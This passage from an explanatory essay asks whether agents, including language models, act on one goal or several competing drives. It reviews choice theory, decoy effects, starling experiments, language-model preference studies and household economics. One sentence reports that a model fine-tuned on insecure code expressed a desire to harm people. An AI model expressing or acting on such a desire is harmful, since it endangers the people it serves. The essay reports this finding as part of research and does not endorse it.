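Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures because they consider cyclic choices incoherent whatever causes them. That seems right for a security researcher worried about exploitation, but the cause matters for deciding between one goal and several. Because the researchers randomised the order of each pair, a model with no competing drives that always chose the first option would still produce cycles in a quarter of triples, as the coin-tosser does. Part of the trend may therefore reflect better models losing a bias towards one position rather than their drives merging.

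Mazeika and colleagues averaged responses over both orders of the options to correct for position effects. GPT-4o picked option A in either order when offered $3,000 or a car, but it consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when the amount was $1,000. They interpreted the habit of picking A as an expression of indifference, and averaging improved the fit. Averaging also makes their measure of preference cycles cleaner, but a model with two drives would pass that test too if the drives kept the same weights throughout the questionnaire.

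A better test of competing drives is to change the context. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini the questions in seven languages and after long logs of programming work, and the utilities stayed highly correlated. This counts against drives that respond to language or a technical context. But shard theory predicts a shift only where the new context resembles one in which some drive earned reward, and it's unclear why programming logs would change how much a model values the outcomes it is ranking. A more demanding test would be to fit the ranking after conversations about one value, such as protecting privacy, and use it to predict choices after conversations about a rival value, such as preventing crime.

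### Long tasks and inconsistent errors

The evidence looks less favourable to a single goal when models work for longer. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same problem at least 30 times and split their errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. A model that always chooses the same wrong answer has only bias. If its answers vary but average out to the correct one, all of its error comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence".

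The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. In every setting, errors became more inconsistent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. This was only partly because harder problems take longer. When the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same problem, the long ones were about as accurate, but variance made up a much larger share of their error. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

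Error-incoherence can rise just because a model improves. If a program passes a test with probability $p$, and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, then the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so variance makes up a share $p$ of the error. A model that improves from a 50 to a 90 per cent pass rate therefore sees its error-incoherence rise from 0.5 to 0.9. Comparisons at equal accuracy, like the one between long and short attempts, avoid this problem.

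High variance in an agent's behaviour doesn't imply several goals, because an agent with a single goal can behave erratically just by pursuing it imperfectly. Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The networks had one objective by construction, but variance made up more of the error in the larger ones because size reduced bias faster than variance. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

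Low variance would not establish a single goal either. A model with two drives might follow one on every programming problem and the other on every safety question, and so answer each one the same way all 30 times. Calculating bias also requires a correct answer, so the measure can't identify a goal that nobody specified. When asked an open-ended question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time, but the researchers could measure only how much the responses varied.

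Looking at several decisions within each attempt would help explain that variation. If a model has one goal and makes independent slips, a cautious choice early in an attempt should not predict whether the next choice will be cautious. If a different drive prevails in each attempt, cautious choices should cluster in some attempts and bold ones in others. A model can also produce such clusters by imitating its own earlier choices, so the researcher would need to hide those choices from it before asking for the next one.

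## The case that choices alone cannot decide

Some theorists believe, based on mathematical results, that even a complete record of an agent's choices would not show whether it has one goal or several drives. Drives with fixed weights combine into a single utility function, so they produce the same choices as a single goal would. Unless an observer limits what counts as an outcome, or how many drives an agent may have, either one goal or several drives can explain any record.

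### Drives that add up to one goal

Suppose a diner has a drive for taste, which scores dishes by $u_1$, and a drive for health, which scores them by $u_2$. The diner picks the dish with the highest weighted sum $U = w_1u_1 + w_2u_2$.

| Dish | Taste ($u_1$) | Health ($u_2$) | $U$ with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | $U$ with weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steak | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| Chicken | 5 | 7 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
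| Frog's legs | 1 | 6 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

When the diner's drives have equal weights, the diner prefers chicken to steak and steak to frog's legs. Someone with no separate drives who valued chicken at 6, steak at 5.5 and frog's legs at 3.5 would make the same choices from every menu and between gambles. An observer can't work out the drives from these totals, because a drive for novelty and a drive for saving money could add up to the same three numbers. This problem arises whenever the conditions of Harsanyi's 1955 theorem hold, because drives can then only combine as a sum with fixed weights.

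An observer can detect the separate drives if their weights change. For example, if the smell of a grill raises the weight on taste to 0.6, the diner switches from chicken to steak, although neither dish has changed.

If an agent combines its drives by some rule other than addition, its choices may or may not show that it has more than one. If the diner multiplied the two scores, the totals would be 18, 35 and 6, which still give a single ranking of the dishes. So does any fixed rule that calculates a dish's total from its own two scores. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, describe a rule that no single ranking can reproduce. A person does the most moral thing available unless it would cost them too much, in which case they do what suits them best. If they can give away a tenth of their savings or nothing, they give the tenth.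 If they could also give away everything, the most moral option would cost too much, so they would give nothing. No single ranking of the three options produces that switch. But if the person instead turned selfish only when the most moral option wasn't moral enough, a single ranking would reproduce all their choices, even though they would still have two motives.

Gambles can reveal other decision rules. Suppose an animal chooses whatever most benefits the drive with the lower average satisfaction. Eating gives its hunger drive 1 and its safety drive 0, and hiding does the reverse. Tossing a coin to decide gives each drive 0.5 on average, so the animal prefers the toss to either eating or hiding for certain. An agent that maximises the expected value of one utility function over those two outcomes would never prefer the toss to both.

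### One utility function for any record

Now suppose the diner picks chicken over steak, steak over frog's legs, and frog's legs over chicken. No utility function over dishes fits these choices, because chicken would need a higher utility than itself. In his 2018 essay on coherence arguments, Shah avoids this problem by attaching utility to whole histories, using the same scoring as the loose account of the mouse. The diner's utility function then covers six events, such as "chicken when the alternative was steak", instead of three dishes. The three events that happened get 1 and the other three get 0, so the circular choices maximise utility.

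Preferences over histories are sometimes genuine. In a reply to Shah for the research group AI Impacts (2021), Katja Grace gives the example of an airline that claims to have money-pumped its customer. The customer pays to fly out and again to fly home, ending up where they started with less money, but they wanted the trip. So an observer who sees an agent going in circles can call it a loss only by assuming that the agent cares where it ends up and not how it got there. That may be a reasonable assumption for a trained network if training rewarded only the final position, since this should have removed any preference for going in circles. But the observer would then be relying on knowledge of the training as well as on the choices.

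Computer scientists met the same difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, the task of working out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that a reward of zero for everything makes every behaviour optimal, since nothing the agent could do would be better. Many other reward functions also fit. To choose among them, they favoured the function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

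Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For instance, doubling every reward leaves the ranking unchanged. More observation can reduce the rest, as moving the cheese helped show what the mouse wanted. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) accept that watching an optimal agent in enough environments would solve this part of the problem, but they argue that doing so does not help when the agent may be irrational.

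### Several rankings for any record

The competing-drives account is just as flexible. Kalai and his co-authors use an example from R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957), in which a diner chooses chicken when the menu offers steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. One ranking can't explain both choices. Kalai and his co-authors let the diner use different rankings for different menus, and they prove that $n-1$ rankings are always enough to explain the diner's choices among $n$ dishes.

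Three dishes are enough to show how the proof works. Take a dish that the diner does not choose from the full menu, in this case chicken. For each of the other dishes, write down a ranking that has that dish first and chicken second:

- steak, chicken, frog's legs;
- frog's legs, chicken, steak.

Whenever the diner picks steak, the ranking that puts steak first explains the choice, and the same goes for frog's legs. The diner doesn't pick chicken from the full menu, so when they do pick it, some other dish must be missing. Chicken is then the best available dish on the ranking that puts the missing dish first. The same argument works with more dishes.

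An observer could offer this diner four menus with more than one option, the three pairs and the full menu, so there are $2\times2\times2\times3=24$ possible records. A single ranking can produce only six of them, but two rankings can produce all 24 if the observer may decide afterwards which one the diner was using for each menu. No record could therefore count against a two-drive account of this kind.

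With longer menus, an observer can at least count how many rankings are needed to explain the choices. Kalai and colleagues suggest that an explanation means less the more rankings it needs. They show that as the number of options $n$ grows, almost all possible patterns of choice need the maximum of $n-1$ rankings, so a pattern that needs only two would be remarkable. But the number of rankings can be a poor guide to the number of drives. If someone always orders the second-cheapest wine on menus drawn from 16 wines, explaining their choices takes four rankings, although one simple rule describes them. For a voter who always supports the middle candidate on a left-right scale, it takes nearly as many rankings as there are candidates when there are very many. Kalai and colleagues remark that two fixed and opposed motives, which the voter tries to balance, might explain this better. An agent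 that compromises between just two drives could therefore appear to have hundreds.

Luce and Raiffa's diner, who switches from chicken to steak when frog's legs are added to the menu, may not have two drives. A kitchen that serves frog's legs is probably a good one, so seeing them on the menu suggests that the steak is good too. Suppose good steak is worth 10 to the diner, chicken 6 and bad steak 2. If the chance of good steak is 30 per cent without frog's legs on the menu and 80 per cent with them, the expected value of steak rises from 4.4 to 8.4. A diner with one fixed utility function would then make the same switch. To rule this out, an experimenter could tell the diner how good the steak is before showing either menu.

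### More drives for more violations

In that proof only one ranking operates at a time, but in many accounts of competing drives, including shard theory, several drives influence the same choice. Ambrus and Rozen (2015) study such agents in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, where each "self" has a utility function. They conclude that unless the number of selves is limited, even a researcher who knows exactly how the selves combine can typically derive no testable prediction.

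One measure of how far an agent departs from a single ranking is how many times it violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This condition requires that an option chosen from a menu is still chosen after some of the other options are removed. A diner who chooses steak when frog's legs are on the menu, but something else when they are not, violates it once. The number of selves needed to explain a record of choices rises in proportion to the number of violations.

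A small example shows how adding drives can account for a violation. Each drive's weight is the gap between its highest and lowest scores on the current menu, so a drive has more influence when its scores differ more. Each dish's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the weight of its drive.

| Drive | Steak | Chicken | Frog's legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary taste | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Extra drive A | 0 | 5 | 5 |
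| Extra drive B | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Extra drive C | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Between steak and chicken, the three extra drives add 28 to each dish's score and cancel out, so chicken wins on ordinary taste, by 30 to 29. They also cancel out on the other two pairs. On the full menu, the weights change and the drives no longer cancel out, so steak scores 34, chicken 33 and frog's legs 29. The extra drives therefore change only the choice from the full menu. An observer who saw another violation could account for it by adding another set of drives.

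*Revealed Conflicting Preferences*, a 2008 version of Ambrus and Rozen's paper, already showed that a finite number of selves can explain any pattern of choices. The working paper *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* adds that, under a further assumption about scale, at most five selves per violation are generally enough. Ten violations would therefore permit 50 drives, which is too many for the account to explain much. Choices can contradict an account that allows only two drives, and economists have developed tests based on such restrictions. The observer still needs a reason for choosing two as the limit, and Ambrus and Rozen stress the need for reliable information about the number of selves.

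### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation that fits the behaviour doesn't solve this problem. They describe a person as a reward function $R$, which records what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Any pair for which $p(R)$ equals the observed behaviour is a possible explanation.

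A diner who always orders chicken may like chicken best and plan well, or may like it least and plan so badly that they always order what they like least. In general, if a planner $p$ and a reward $R$ fit an agent's choices, so do the opposite reward, $-R$, and a planner that reverses the reward before applying $p$. A program for the reversed pair is only a few symbols longer, so simplicity gives almost no reason to reject it.

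Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any explanation that fits must generate the person's whole behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. Some absurd explanations have programs almost that short. One has a planner that produces exactly this behaviour whatever the person wants. Another, much like Shah's, rewards the person for doing whatever they do.

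Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible explanation is longer than these, because it has to include how strong each bias is and when it operates. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to include such details. They call this part of their argument a conjecture. It seems plausible for people, but less so for a small network whose behaviour might follow from a short goal and a standard search procedure.

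The argument concerns a single reward function, but it also makes drives hard to count, because a planner can contain almost anything. A smoker may have one drive for health and another for cigarettes, or may want only health and have a planner that fails when an open packet is nearby. A program for either explanation has to specify when the smoker gives in, so there is little reason to expect one to be much shorter than the other.

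People nevertheless constantly judge what others want, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions do not come from observing behaviour. They hope a machine given a few of these assumptions could infer the rest.

### Predicting choices in advance

Critics can accept the mathematics and still think the question may be answerable. The LessWrong post *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* calls Shah's argument technically sound, but objects that a utility function built after the fact does not help anyone predict what the agent will do. A fairer test would start with restricted versions of the one-goal and several-drives accounts, written down in advance. Researchers would fit both to the same choices, using the same number of free parameters (numbers adjusted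 to fit the data), and then compare their predictions for situations left out of the fitting.

The number of parameters matters because a more flexible account can fit chance variation. Suppose an agent picks a doughnut over an apple 60 per cent of the time in every room. In ten choices in each of four rooms, it picks the doughnut 5, 7, 4 and 8 times. A single-goal account with one rate for all rooms estimates that rate at 60 per cent. A competing-drives account with a separate rate for each room fits better, giving these 40 choices a probability about 8.6 times as high. Suppose the agent then makes ten more choices in each room and picks the doughnut six times in each. Using the rates already estimated, the single-goal account gives the new choices a probability about 9.8 times as high as the competing-drives account does.

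The observer could give both accounts four adjustable parameters by assuming that the single-goal agent has a different belief in each room about how fresh the doughnut is. But both accounts would then predict the same choice rates in those rooms, so testing them on held-out choices of the same kind could not tell them apart. The observer needs a situation where their predictions differ.

*A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* offers a model that could make such a prediction. One shard likes doughnuts, another likes being thin, and each has a number of "bids" that depends on the context. The doughnut shard outbids the other by 10 to 1 when there is a doughnut in the room and by 5 to 1 when there is one next door. When there is a mirror, the other shard outbids it by 10 to 1. The post leaves open how to combine contexts. With one doughnut in the room and another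 next door, the doughnut shard would have 15 bids if they add and 50 if they multiply. Choosing between these rules after seeing the agent's behaviour would give the model an extra parameter.

Suppose the agent's chance of eating the doughnut equals the doughnut shard's share of the bids, which is about 91 per cent in a room with a doughnut but no mirror. If researchers have seen the agent only in rooms with either a doughnut or a mirror, they can test the model on a room with both. Adding the bids gives each shard 11 and multiplying them gives each 10, so under either rule the model predicts that the agent will eat the doughnut half the time. An agent with a fixed rate of exchange between doughnuts and thinness should still eat it about 91 per cent of the time, unless it learns something about the consequences from the mirror. According to the post, it would count against a shard model if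 no consistent function from contexts to bids predicted the agent's behaviour, or if the best function were little more than a list of situations and the agent's move in each.

If one restricted account predicted held-out choices better than a rival, that would favour it over that rival, but it would not rule out a different single-goal account that nobody had tested. No such comparison could separate Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pairs, because they predict exactly the same behaviour everywhere. To tell those apart, a researcher would have to change what the agent wants without changing how it plans.

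### Whether stated preferences are drives

A language model's choices between described outcomes may also have little to do with what drives the rest of its behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026) tests this on the seven models whose fitted rankings predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944.

The researchers offered the models outcomes from these rankings as incentives. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The researchers told the model that its piece was a competition entry and that, if it won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving a number of people or animals or enacting a policy. For each comparison, the model did the same task twice, once for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models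 judged which piece was better without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

The work done for preferred outcomes won 51.2 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 48.7 to 53.6, which is consistent with chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. A larger gap between the two outcomes in the model's ranking made no difference. The models did no better work when it could save 1,000 human lives than in a competition with no stated prize. Letting them reason before they wrote essays didn't help either.

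The tasks did leave room for improvement. When the researchers added a plea to do well, the work won 76.8 per cent of comparisons, and the benefit was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. Promising to fund something harmful made the work worse, and it won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons against work with no stated prize. The models therefore did respond to some descriptions of consequences. But the researchers chose the harmful causes because training had probably taught models to avoid them, and did not take them from each model's ranking.

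One explanation is that the rankings describe only how models answer questions about outcomes. In that case, the consistency of a ranking is poor evidence of whether a model has one goal or competing drives. The models may also care about the outcomes but doubt that the sponsor exists. Or a model whose one goal is to do what the user asks might write equally well for any sponsor, since the prize doesn't change the request. Researchers could test for disbelief by giving a model control of a real sum of money and checking whether its allocations follow its ranking.

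The null result may also be specific to effort. Katarina Slama and colleagues, in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns but had mixed or no effects on task performance. The incentive study also tested seven models that did not include the most capable ones available, because of cost. A stated preference should count as a drive only if it predicts some behaviour other than answers to the same kind of question.

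## Preference reversals triggered by context

Drives with fixed weights produce the same choices as a single goal, so an observer trying to detect separate drives has to look for a change in the weights. The most direct sign would be a preference reversal, in which an agent switches its choice between two options even though the options themselves have not changed. The trigger may be a cue or setting, the agent's own state, or an extra option that the agent does not choose.

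Suppose a shopper has one drive for quality and another for saving money. An ordinary beer scores 4 for quality and 8 for cheapness, and a fine beer scores 7 and 4. If each drive has a weight of 0.5, the ordinary beer totals 6 and the fine beer 5.5, so the shopper chooses the ordinary beer. If the weights add up to 1, the shopper switches to the fine beer when the weight on quality passes 4/7, or about 0.57.

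On the competing-drives account, any of the three triggers could move the weight across this point. Shopping for a party might strengthen the drive for quality, and a head cold might weaken it. A third beer, slightly worse than the fine one and much more expensive, might make the fine one look less expensive and so weaken the drive to save. A defender of a single goal can easily explain the party and the cold, since guests add to the benefit of good beer and a blocked nose reduces it. The third beer is harder to explain, because the shopper doesn't want it.

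### Options that nobody picks

In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982), Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto asked people to choose between two products in categories such as cars, restaurants and beers. Two weeks later, 93 people made the same choices with a third product added, which was worse than one of the original two but not worse than the other. Psychologists call this third product a decoy. The product that was better than the decoy gained nine percentage points in share, a result known as the attraction effect. Itamar Simonson's *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989) demonstrated a compromise effect, in which an option gains share when a new option makes it the middle one. Both effects tended to be stronger when people expected to justify their choices.

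A single ranking blurred by random error can't produce the attraction effect, as Natenzon (2016), in *Preference reversal or limited sampling?*, points out. If each option has a fixed utility plus an error, then

$$P(A \text{ from } A,B,C) = P(U_A>U_B \text{ and } U_A>U_C) \le P(U_A>U_B) = P(A \text{ from } A,B).$$

If adding an option doesn't change how an agent ranks the others, it can't make the agent choose one of them more often, because that one now has to beat two rivals instead of one. Natenzon discusses this in connection with female túngara frogs, whose choice of mates biologists had called irrational. He offers a different explanation, that the frogs have only limited information.

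Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, show how a decoy could supply information. Suppose a chooser knows nothing about options A and B or the decoy D, so all six possible rankings are equally likely. The chooser then learns that B is better than D. That leaves the rankings BAD, BDA and ABD, written from best to worst. B ranks above A in two of the three, so the chance that B is better than A has risen from 1/2 to 2/3, and someone who wants only the best option should now pick B.

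Their full model covers choices between gambles, which Douglas Wedell had studied in 1991. In one problem, people could take an 83 per cent chance of $12 or a 67 per cent chance of $15, each worth about $10 on average. The decoy was either a 78 per cent chance of $10, which has worse odds and a smaller prize than the first gamble, or a 62 per cent chance of $13, which is worse than the second in both ways. In about 20 per cent of such pairs of problems, people switched gambles when the decoy changed, each time choosing the one that was better than the decoy in both ways.

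The simulated chooser in the model multiplies each probability by its prize, with some error, and separately notes which probabilities and prizes are larger. It then picks the gamble with the highest expected value given both observations. When the multiplication has no error, the decoy adds no information and no reversals occur, but reversals become more common as the error grows. After adjusting three parameters, Howes and colleagues matched Wedell's results to within about 1.2 percentage points on average. The model also correctly produced no reversals for a decoy that was worse than both gambles.

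A similar argument can explain the compromise effect. Suppose an option's value is the product of two independent scores, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Among three options, the highest score averages 0.75, the middle one 0.5 and the lowest 0.25. An option in the middle on both scores is therefore worth 0.25 on average, while one that is best on one score and worst on the other is worth about 0.19. If the scores were added instead, the middle option would have no advantage.

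The model does less well with phantom decoys, which are better than one of the real options but turn out to be unavailable. It predicts that a phantom decoy makes people less likely to choose the option it beats. One experiment with gambles found this, but experiments with consumer products mostly found an increase or no clear effect. In one of the consumer product experiments, only 27 of 262 people consistently behaved as the model predicts, and 79 consistently did the opposite.

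To test whether a decoy works by informing people, a researcher could tell them how it was chosen. If the researcher tosses a coin to select one of two beers and then adds a slightly worse version of it, the worse version gives no evidence about which original is better, so the chance that B is better goes back to 1/2. If the attraction effect were just as strong as before, that would favour a shift of weights over an inference about quality. The two original options should also be nearly equal in value, because neither explanation predicts that a decoy will make people give up something far better. Most earlier studies used options that were nearly equal, according to *The effect of expected value on attraction effect preference reversals* (Farmer, Warren and colleagues, 2017).

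### Hungry starlings

Animals have to learn about a decoy by using it, which may change how hungry they are. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, tested whether hunger alone could produce reversals that look like decoy effects.

In one experiment, starlings chose between a larger meal after a longer delay and a smaller meal after a shorter one. Both gave the same amount of food per second of delay, but the birds also had to wait 60 seconds between choices, so the larger meal provided more food over a session. A third option, the decoy, was either a large meal after a very long delay or a very small meal after a short delay. Birds that trained with the large-meal decoy therefore ate more.

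The researchers compared the birds' preferences in three conditions:

- With no decoys, they gave the birds extra food to match what each decoy would have supplied. The birds preferred the larger meal more strongly when they had received less extra food (p < 0.01).
- With decoys and no control of food intake, preferences shifted in the same direction (p = 0.06).
- With decoys and extra food to equalise intake, the researchers detected no shift (p = 0.68).

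Adding a decoy also made no detectable difference when the birds' food intake was the same. Each group in the decoy experiments had only six birds, so failing to detect an effect is weak evidence that none exists. The first condition is stronger evidence because it produced the shift without a decoy. Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that similar differences may explain earlier results with grey jays, but they do not claim that hunger explains every inconsistency in animal choice. Before the final test in the grey jay study, one group had collected about 62 raisins per bird and the other about 25.

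Their explanation uses a single goal. Each extra unit of food improves a starling's prospects less than the one before, so choosing the option that yields less food reduces a hungry bird's prospects more than a well-fed bird's. But a hunger drive that puts more weight on meal size would produce the same three results. The experiment shows that the decoy affected the birds' choices through their state, but not whether that state changed the weight on meal size or changed which option best served a fixed goal.

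An animal's past hunger can also affect its choices. In *State-dependent learning and suboptimal choice*, Pompilio and Kacelnik describe starlings that learned to get identical food from two sources, but were hungrier when learning about one of them. The birds later preferred that source, however hungry they were when choosing. Shard theory can explain this if food is a stronger reward for a hungrier bird. A bird with one goal could also make this choice if it remembered how much each source benefited it but not how much food it received.

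### Cues and settings

In 1997, Adrian North, David Hargreaves and Jennifer McKendrick reported that French wine outsold German wine in a supermarket when French music was playing, and German wine outsold French when the music was German. The French music might have strengthened shoppers' taste for French things, as the sight of nearby cheese might strengthen a cheese drive in the maze network. Or the music might only have reminded shoppers which wines were there, or made them think of a dinner that one wine would suit better.

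Many settings also give an agent information about what to expect. *A Bayesian model of context-sensitive value attribution* presents a model in which the incentive value of a reward depends on its context. An agent that always infers value in the same way can therefore respond differently to the same reward in two places. So a reversal between settings is weak evidence of competing drives until the researcher knows what the agent has inferred from each setting.

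### Reframed tasks for language models

Researchers can easily change the wording of a language model's task while leaving the payoffs alone. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a working paper from the US Federal Reserve, did this with the dictator game. Player A proposes how to divide a sum of money with Player B. If B refuses the offer, A keeps everything, so a purely self-interested A should offer nothing. The researchers asked models either to advise Player A, to play the game described as between "you" and "me", or to take the role of Player A in a game described from outside. Their regressions imply these average offers, as percentages of the sum:

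| Model | Advising Player A | Playing directly | Taking the role of Player A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1 | 16 | 44 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6 | 29 | 51 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1 | 46 | 45 |
| OLMo 2 | 53 | 51 | 54 |
| Gemma 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three models are fairer as players than as advisers, which could mean that a drive for fairness gets stronger when they play, or that they have a single goal of doing what the user wants. A model with only that goal might recommend that a client keep the money, and then behave like a fair-minded person when asked to play one. When Cook and colleagues disguised the game as a currency trade, both Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero. The models' written reasoning suggested that the disguise worked partly by keeping them from recalling research on such games. The original wording had therefore given them information about how people usually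 play.

The researchers also changed the models' internal activity with a steering vector. The vector was the difference between a model's activations when a prompt described it as "rationally optimizing" and when a prompt described it as "fair and equitable". Adding the vector moved offers in the dictator game towards zero, and subtracting it moved them towards an equal split. Even Gemma 3 made more equal offers when the researchers subtracted enough of it. The vector may have weakened or strengthened a fairness drive, but it came from prompts that told the model how to behave, so it may instead have changed what the model took its instructions to be.

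Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested the effect of a larger menu. They asked 12 models to choose between investments, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. They then added a third investment that was worse than both originals. If $D$ is the resulting change in the logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B, the model's score is

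$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{2}{1+e^{|D|}}.$$

A score of 1 means that the odds stayed the same, and a change from 3:1 to 6:1 gives a score of 2/3. Average scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for the smaller Llama 3.1 model. Yet every model consistently favoured investments that were better in both respects, and cycles were rare. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the menu affects the strength of a model's preference more than which investment it prefers. Reversals should appear only when two investments are almost equally attractive.

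The argument about orderings doesn't explain these results, because learning that A and B both beat C gives no reason to favour A or B over the other. But a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the weights have shifted. If a longer menu made a model less decisive, so that its odds fell from 9:1 to 3:1, its score would be 0.5 even if it still traded return against risk at the same rate. Buchanan and Foster connect low scores with position bias, but the two measures have a correlation of only about 0.24 across the 12 models in their results.

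They also trained two copies of the smaller Llama model to follow a known utility function,

$$V = \mu - \beta R,$$

where $\mu$ is the expected return, $R$ is the average squared return and $\beta$ is the aversion to risk. The copy with the higher $\beta$ scored 0.800, lower than the original model. So even a model trained to follow one utility function can show some of the effect. A more informative test would estimate $\beta$ from menus of two investments and again from menus of three. If the model had only become less decisive, $\beta$ should stay the same, but a shift in the weights on return and risk would change it.

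### A different character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, proposes that a language model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text. Later training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the finished system behaves, according to the paper. A prompt might therefore also change a model's choices by bringing out a different character.

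Marks and colleagues cite cases where narrow training changed apparently unrelated behaviour. A model trained to write insecure code expressed a desire to harm people, and one trained to use archaic bird names said that the United States had 38 states. They explain that each kind of text is evidence about who is writing it. For example, someone who uses those bird names probably lives in the nineteenth century.

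Two drives within one agent can influence the same decision, and changing their weights should affect only the trade-offs that involve them. A new character can bring different beliefs, a different way of speaking and its own complete ranking of preferences. If the currency wording brings out the character of a hard-nosed trader, the model's answers to unrelated questions should change along with its offer, whereas they should stay the same if the wording only weakens a drive for fairness.

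Cook and colleagues changed the character directly by asking models to respond as one of 60 fictional people. The choice of person explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but less than 6 per cent in each of six other models. Models often took on a person's voice but still favoured a nearly equal split. Mistral Small 3.1, for example, offered 45 per cent when playing an accountant and defended the offer in professional terms. In such cases the model's manner changed much more than its values did. Marks and colleagues themselves are unsure how much of a system's behaviour its character explains.

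### A cue that carries no information

A cleaner test needs a cue that carries no information about payoffs and doesn't change the agent's state, but that was present earlier when the agent was rewarded for following one drive. A researcher could pay people for picking high-quality goods in a blue room and for finding bargains in a green one. Later, they would toss a coin to decide which room to enter, then buy one of two beers they had already tasted, at stated prices and with their own money. An agent with one fixed goal should trade quality against price at the same rate in both rooms. If the drives compete, people should pay more for quality in the blue room than in the green one.

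The researcher should vary the prices to find where each person becomes indifferent between the beers, because counting reversals could miss a real shift. In the earlier example, raising the weight on quality from 0.5 to 0.55 would still leave the ordinary beer ahead, by 5.8 to 5.65. Before people choose, the researcher should also ask them to predict how much they will enjoy each beer and to report their thirst and mood, to check that the room hasn't changed their beliefs or their state.

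Someone who thinks people have a single goal might answer that they respond to the room out of a habit that is useful where rooms do matter. *Irrational choice and the value of information* argues similarly that starlings seem irrational in an experiment where they can't use information because their minds suit a world where they can. To test this explanation, the researcher could repeat the choices until people have had ample opportunity to learn that the room makes no difference. If their rate of exchange still depended on the room, a single utility function could fit their choices only by assigning value to the room itself.

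For a language model, the researcher could replace the rooms with earlier conversations about quality or thrift, and tell the model that the conversation was chosen at random. Asking the model to state the payoffs would check its beliefs, and a few unrelated questions would help detect a change of character.

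## Tests that economists use to tell one decision-maker from several

Economists who study families face much the same problem. A survey records what a household bought and what it paid, but not which member wanted what. The *unitary model* treats the household as one person with one utility function. In the *collective model*, which Pierre-André Chiappori introduced in 1988, each member has their own utility function, much as each drive in an agent might have its own goal. The model assumes only that the members reach an efficient outcome, however they settle their differences. An outcome is efficient if no affordable alternative would make one member better off without making another worse off. Economists have worked out which purchases would contradict each model.

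Suppose a couple spends £100 a month on clothes. The wife, deciding alone, would spend 70 per cent of it on women's clothing, and the husband would spend 20 per cent. If their utility functions are weighted sums of logarithms, a common assumption, the couple spends the average of the two, weighted by each partner's influence. With equal influence, they spend £45 on women's clothing. If the wife's share of influence rises to 0.6, they spend £50. As long as influence stays constant, the couple buys exactly what one person with fixed tastes would buy, so every test of the unitary model depends on something that changes the partners' influence.

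### Who receives the money

If a household acts as one decision-maker, its spending should depend on how much money it has but not on which member receives it. Economists call this *income pooling*. To test it, they need cases where money moves from one partner to the other while prices, total income and tastes stay the same. Comparing wives who earn more with wives who earn less is not a reliable test, because a woman with a demanding job may need more clothes for it, whoever decides what the couple buys.

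Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, studied a British policy change of the late 1970s, when the government replaced tax relief that had gone mainly to fathers with a child benefit paid to mothers. In the Family Expenditure Survey, spending on women's and children's clothing rose relative to men's clothing at about the same time. Clothing is useful here because an observer can usually tell who will wear it.

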